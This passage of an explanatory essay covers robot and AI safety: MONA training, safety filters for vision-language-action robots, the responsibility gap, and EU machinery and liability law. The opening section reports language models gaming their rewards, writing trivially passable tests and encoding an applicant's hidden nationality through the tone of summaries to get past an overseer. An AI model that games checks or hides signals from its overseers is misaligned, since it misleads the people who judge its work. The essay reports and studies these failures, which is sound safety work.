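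In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which poor programs could pass. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the third experiment, a language model summarised each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the summaries never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through their tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decision.

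The hidden signals returned when the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its score as the approval. To prevent this, the overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how well it worked.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. If an arm earns a point for any correct placement, it can earn one by taking out a sorted item and putting it back in a single pick, without relying on later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. MONA changes only what training encourages, so it doesn't block any action when the robot is in use.

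But the learner also misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers' example is AlphaGo's move 37 in a 2016 game of Go, which baffled experts at the time and later turned out to be brilliant. Melanie Mitchell's simulated robot Robby is a closer case. When it walked past a can so that it could find its way back, an overseer who thought as she had at the time would probably have marked the step as a mistake, and training would have removed the behaviour. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead.

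### A new policy every week

A simpler restriction is to freeze the policy before use, so that the robot in the warehouse runs the same policy that engineers tested. But freezing fixes only the robot's response to each picture, and new pictures can still lead to new behaviour. A frozen policy also can't adapt, so a robot that handles a new kind of bag badly will go on doing so.

If a robot keeps learning while it works, it may learn to handle the new bag, but each update makes the earlier tests less relevant. Google's engineers compromised by updating their robots weekly, mainly because updating a whole fleet after every attempt was impractical. Before each release, they used held-out recordings to estimate which saved version would sort best. In their robot classroom experiments, a new policy took over data collection only if it performed better than the last one.

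This schedule gives engineers a fixed policy to test, but a new version that sorts more cans and also breaks more glass would pass a test that counts only sorted objects. It makes sense to test separately for known kinds of damage, and to keep the previous version in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

The box around the trays doesn't depend on the policy, so it applies to every new version of the policy without further proof. The same is true of a shield, as long as the robot and its surroundings still match the model. External limits like these are therefore most valuable when the policy changes often.

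### Safety layers for large models

Since 2025, researchers have been adding barrier functions to robots controlled by vision-language-action models. These models don't output the positions of obstacles, so a filter that uses barrier functions has to get them elsewhere. In Hu and colleagues' filter, AEGIS, a separate vision-language model identifies the most important obstacle. Other software finds that object in the depth image and draws an ellipsoid around it. The filter then keeps this ellipsoid apart from another one around the robot's hand.

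The researchers tested the AEGIS filter with the model π0.5 in 1,600 simulated episodes in which an obstacle stood near the target or in the way. The share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and that of completed tasks from 57.8% to 67.5%. The filter probably helped with the tasks because the unfiltered robot often knocked over things that could then hide the object it was looking for.

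The robot still collided in 31% of episodes, even though the paper contains a proof that the hand will never hit the obstacle. The proof covers only the hand, and the rest of the arm had no protection. It also assumes that the software has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses it completely. In practice, the software sometimes chose the wrong object or misjudged its position. It also discarded the outermost 20% of the measured points to remove errors, which could cut off part of the obstacle.

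On long tasks, the share completed fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues found that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions, such as unusually high ones, that were rare in the model's training data. The model then behaved erratically and failed to return to the task. A safety filter can therefore itself cause distribution shift. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this problem with a method that guides the robot back to its task after it avoids an obstacle, and reports fewer collisions and more completed tasks than with AEGIS.

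Another approach builds the barrier condition into the process that generates the movements, instead of correcting them afterwards. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports that, in the same set of simulated tasks, this method completed 81.62% of tasks and avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes, which still leaves a collision in about one episode in six.

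Moving obstacles are harder for AEGIS because it identifies the obstacle only once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one small part of π0.5 reliably indicates which object the robot is about to approach. Their filter reads this signal at every step and treats every other object as an obstacle, while a fast tracker updates their positions. They compared it with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start but never updated it. The table shows averages over four groups of tasks.

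| Obstacles | Filter | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | None | 82.3% | 56.4% | 15.8% |
| Still | Position fixed at the start | 20.8% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
| Still | Updated at every step | 27.4% | 69.3% | 56.8% |
| Moving | None | 76.3% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Moving | Position fixed at the start | 70.8% | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| Moving | Updated at every step | 26.9% | 69.1% | 55.8% |

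The fixed filter did almost nothing to prevent collisions with moving obstacles. In one group of tasks, the robot collided in 90.5% of episodes with the filter and 90.0% without any filter. The updated filter did much better, but it takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available for each step. Park and colleagues also protect only the robot's hand.

The last column is the most useful because it measures how often the robot completed its task without a collision. A robot can avoid collisions by standing still, and a careless one may still finish its task. Even with the better filter, the robot succeeded on both measures in only slightly more than half of the episodes. The simulated scenes were designed to provoke collisions, so rates in an ordinary workplace could be quite different.

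### Harms that nobody listed

A filter can prevent only the harms that someone has stated and that the robot's sensors can detect. In these tests, a collision means touching an obstacle, so crushing the target object doesn't count. A warehouse can forbid cracking the contents of a box, but a camera can't see inside, so the arm would need a rule based on something it can measure, such as a limit on how abruptly the box may stop.

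A waste-sorting robot could obey every limit set for Google's robots and still start a fire. Suppose it picks up a broken toy and puts it with the waste paper, without leaving the box, hitting anything or exceeding 7 newtons. If the toy contains a damaged lithium battery, the paper may catch fire hours later. Engineers could add a rule about batteries, but the robot would have to recognise one inside a toy. MONA doesn't require a list of harms, but it might not help here either, because an overseer who saw only the toy might well approve every step.

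## Who answers for behaviour that nobody specified, and what does the law require?

A robot may injure someone with a movement that no engineer chose or thought to forbid. People usually hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified and the manufacturer when it doesn't. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some harms caused by learning machines, it is unfair to hold either responsible.

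### The argument from control

His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. We can justly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, so they lack enough control over its actions.
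3. We therefore cannot justly hold anyone responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Matthias illustrates the first premise with a candle. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Everyone knows what a candle normally does, and this knowledge gives the user control. An operating manual gives users of a more complicated machine the same control, but it can't describe behaviour that the machine hasn't learned yet.

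To support the second premise, he describes how programmers gradually lose control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find a fault and correct it, but one who trains a neural network can only test it from outside. If the network keeps learning while in use, the tests go out of date. Such a machine will also make mistakes because it learns by trying things. His example closest to a sorting robot is an improved version of Sony's robot dog AIBO, which learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched the dog on.

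### A thrown parcel

Suppose the push-then-grasp arm keeps learning after a warehouse buys it. For months it frees parcels with gentle pushes. It then learns that faster pushes work more often, and one of them knocks a small, heavy box off the belt, which breaks a worker's wrist. The arm never pushed this fast in the manufacturer's tests, and the warehouse followed the manual.

On Matthias's view, blaming the engineers would be unjust because they could not have predicted the push. The warehouse's operators knew even less about how the arm worked.

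But the engineers could have controlled the push without predicting it, so the second premise's step from "cannot predict" to "cannot control" is not justified. A limit on the tool's speed, or a screen between the belt and the worker, would have worked against any fast push, even one nobody had imagined. If the engineers left out both, they had some control and didn't use it.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. In this case, the manufacturer chose to sell an arm that keeps learning, and the warehouse chose to put people near it. Matthias partly anticipates this reply in a footnote, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn if the manual doesn't properly warn of the dangers. But he treats this as a separate issue and adds that there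 may be no safer system to choose.

A company can usually sort parcels with written rules instead of a learned method. In Amazon's fleet test, the engineers' rules did only slightly worse than the best learned method.

Matthias also denies that statistics can settle who is responsible. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, he writes, doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will make no errors. This is true, but a company that knows the failure rate still knows what risk it is choosing to take. Suppose an arm throws a parcel dangerously once in 10 million picks. A single arm making one pick every 3 seconds around the clock would do this about once a year, and a fleet making 5 million picks a day would do it about every two days. The fleet's manager can't predict which worker a parcel will hit, but can predict that injuries will happen unless something changes, which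 is much the same reason we blame a driver who speeds past a school.

Responsibility for taking a risk still differs from responsibility for a particular push. If the company tested the arm, limited its speed, put up a screen and warned its staff, its decision may have been reasonable even though someone got hurt. Perhaps nobody is to blame then. Matthias himself gives an example of an accident without a culprit, and it involves no learning. A technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Johnson's reply therefore makes the responsibility gap much smaller but doesn't close it.

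### Paying without blame

Another reply is that the law can make someone pay without blaming anyone, which lawyers call *strict liability*. The legal scholar David Vladeck proposed this in 2014 for driverless-car accidents that nobody can explain. Matthias mostly discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. But he notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

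Strict liability can also prevent injuries. Suppose each dangerous throw costs the manufacturer 200,000 euros in compensation. If one pick in 10 million leads to such a throw, this adds an average of 2 cents to the cost of each pick, or 576 euros a day for one arm. A screen that costs 5,000 euros and stops every box would pay for itself in nine days. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to fit one even if no court would call the company careless. These figures are invented, but the incentive works the same way with others.

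However, strict liability settles who pays but leaves some of the moral question open. For Matthias, responsible people are those who should be able to explain their intentions when asked, or whom others can rightly resent or praise. The injured worker may want an explanation and an apology, which an insurance payment doesn't provide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* warns that people who work on ethics and policy may underestimate how far existing regulation, such as product liability, can reach. In the European Union, both safety and liability rules would apply to the thrown parcel.

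### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. One concern behind the new rules, listed in a marked-up draft published by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022), is whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning before they sell a product. This is close to Matthias's second premise.

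Annex III of the Regulation contains the safety requirements. Section 1.2.1 has three that apply specifically to the control systems of machines whose behaviour or logic is wholly or partly "self-evolving", and which their makers designed to work with different degrees of autonomy:

- The control system must not cause the machine to perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- It must allow the recording of data on how software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must ensure that this data remains available for one year after collection, solely to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies.
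- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

The first requirement would not clearly forbid the fast push. The arm stayed inside its movement space, and only the box left it. Whether the arm went beyond its task depends on how the manufacturer defined that task. Pushing falls outside "lift parcels from the belt" but arguably within "separate parcels". A manufacturer that wants to allow unplanned methods therefore has a reason to choose the broader definition.

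The second requirement may do little to explain why the arm pushed so hard, because it covers the decisions of safety systems, such as a detector that stops the arm when a person comes close. If the sorting policy isn't part of a safety system, this requirement doesn't oblige the manufacturer to record the policy's decisions.

Section 1.3.3, a more general rule, fits the accident better. It requires precautions against falling or ejected objects, and it applies however the machine came to eject them. A manufacturer can know that a box might fly off a moving belt without foreseeing that the robot would learn to push it. Guards must also, where possible, protect people from ejected objects.

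Before selling the machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, including hazards that are foreseeable at that time as an "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour. Whether this covers the thrown box could be disputed, because the manufacturer intended the arm to learn better pushes but not dangerous ones. A court or authority would have to decide whether the danger was foreseeable. Robots have learned to push in many documented cases, so it would be hard to argue that nobody could have expected pushing at all.

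Other rules limit what the machine may learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. The European Union expressly applies this to changes made during the machine's "learning phase". An arm could therefore learn a new picking order but not a higher speed limit near people.

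Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate to operators "what it is going to do and why". A light could warn that the arm is about to push. The reason is harder to give, because a neural network that rates possible movements doesn't produce an explanation that a warehouse worker could use.

All these requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the Regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible.

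### Which systems need an outside assessment

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves. Annex I, Part A lists six categories with stricter procedures, and a summary by the European Parliament describes assessment by a third party as compulsory for all six. Two of them concern learning:

- safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions
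- machines with embedded systems of this kind that the manufacturer hasn't sold separately, in which case the procedure covers only those systems

A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. A learned detector that stops the arm when it detects a person performs a safety function, so an outside body may have to examine it if its behaviour counts as self-evolving. The policy that decides which parcel to push does not perform a safety function unless it also has a protective role, so there may be no outside examination of the policy that learned the dangerous push.

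This division makes some sense, because an independent detector or speed limit works whatever the policy has learned. But the protection must cover the right hazard. A detector that stops the arm when someone comes within a metre won't help a worker standing two metres away when a box flies off the belt.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including some safety components of products. The Act originally listed machinery among the products to which these rules applied directly, so a manufacturer might have had to satisfy both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, changed this on 27 July 2026.

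It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few articles of the Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, including the one that classifies systems as high-risk. The European Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Monitoring and reporting are especially useful for behaviour that appears only after a robot has been working for months.

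From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, manufacturers must follow the Machinery Regulation as it stands. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's own rules for high-risk AI in products until 2 August 2028, so the move itself doesn't create this delay. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

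The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. According to the lawmakers' explanation, a system that only improves performance or automates work has no safety function. A sorting policy would therefore not meet the first condition, but it might meet the second. It isn't obvious whether it counts as a malfunction when a robot pushes a box exactly as trained and the box hits a worker.

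Manufacturers often show that they comply with EU safety law by following *harmonised standards*, technical documents that the EU formally recognises for this purpose. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that none of the harmonised standards available under the Machinery Regulation dealt with AI. Manufacturers therefore could not yet use the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, as a recognised way to show that learned behaviour complies. Until the Machinery Regulation has harmonised standards that cover AI, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

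### Who pays for the injury

The Machinery Regulation sets conditions for selling and using the arm. Compensation for the worker's injured wrist falls mainly under national law and the EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date.

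Under the directive, the worker must prove the injury, a defect in the arm, and a causal link between the two. As in Vladeck's proposal, the manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider, among other things, the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

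The safety rules can help the worker's claim. If the worker shows that the arm broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court must presume that the arm was defective, although the manufacturer can rebut this presumption. An arm sold without precautions against ejected boxes could break such a requirement. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which may reveal more than the one-year safety record.

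Some countries allow manufacturers a defence that resembles Matthias's argument. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that its own engineers did not foresee the defect is not enough, so a company that never tested hard pushes could not rely on its own ignorance.

### Outside the EU

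Although the United Kingdom has left the EU, Northern Ireland still applies some EU product rules under an agreement called the Windsor Framework. A note to the Northern Ireland Assembly from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026) confirms that the Machinery Regulation is listed in Annex 2 of that agreement. A manufacturer selling the arm in Belfast would therefore need to consider the same rules on self-evolving behaviour as one selling it in Dublin.

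American federal law is more general. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An employer might argue that nobody had recognised the danger of a push the arm had only just learned, but an inspector could reply that objects flying off conveyor belts are a familiar hazard, whatever the cause. Most injured employees can also claim workers' compensation without proving that anyone was at fault.

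### Frozen or still learning

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it isn't clear whether the phrase covers a frozen policy, meaning one that no longer changes after training. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, a summary by the testing and certification company Intertek, argues that it may, because what matters is whether a system can adapt its behaviour, not when it learned. A longer version posted by Cristal Standards (2025) expressly includes frozen reinforcement learning systems. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it benefits from a broad reading, and its view is not official.

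The narrower reading fits the text better. The Regulation refers to a "learning phase" and to hazards that arise during a machine's life as its behaviour evolves. Its introduction describes machines that "can learn to perform new actions" while working on defined tasks. A frozen policy may produce a new action when the robot handles a new parcel, but the policy itself doesn't evolve. Manufacturers would still be unwise to depend on this reading, because the available chapters of the Commission's guide to the Regulation are drafts that may still change, according to IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machine safety.

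| Rule | Frozen policy | Policy that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions against ejected objects | Required | Required |
| Defined task and movement space, safety data, correction at all times | Disputed | Required if the machine is designed for varying levels of autonomy |
| Third-party assessment | Disputed, and only for safety functions | Only for safety functions |
| Product liability | For defects | For defects, with the ability to keep learning as an explicit factor |

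A policy that engineers freeze but replace every week falls between the two columns. The risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees when it sells the machine. An update that creates a new hazard the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan for may count as a *substantial modification*, but only if it requires certain new protective measures, such as a guard that involves altering the existing safety control system. Whoever makes a substantial modification must have the machine's compliance assessed again.

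The same rule could apply to a warehouse that retrains the arm on its own parcels without involving the manufacturer. It is harder to apply when the arm learns the dangerous push by itself, because the duty falls on the person who carries out the modification, and in this case no person carried one out.
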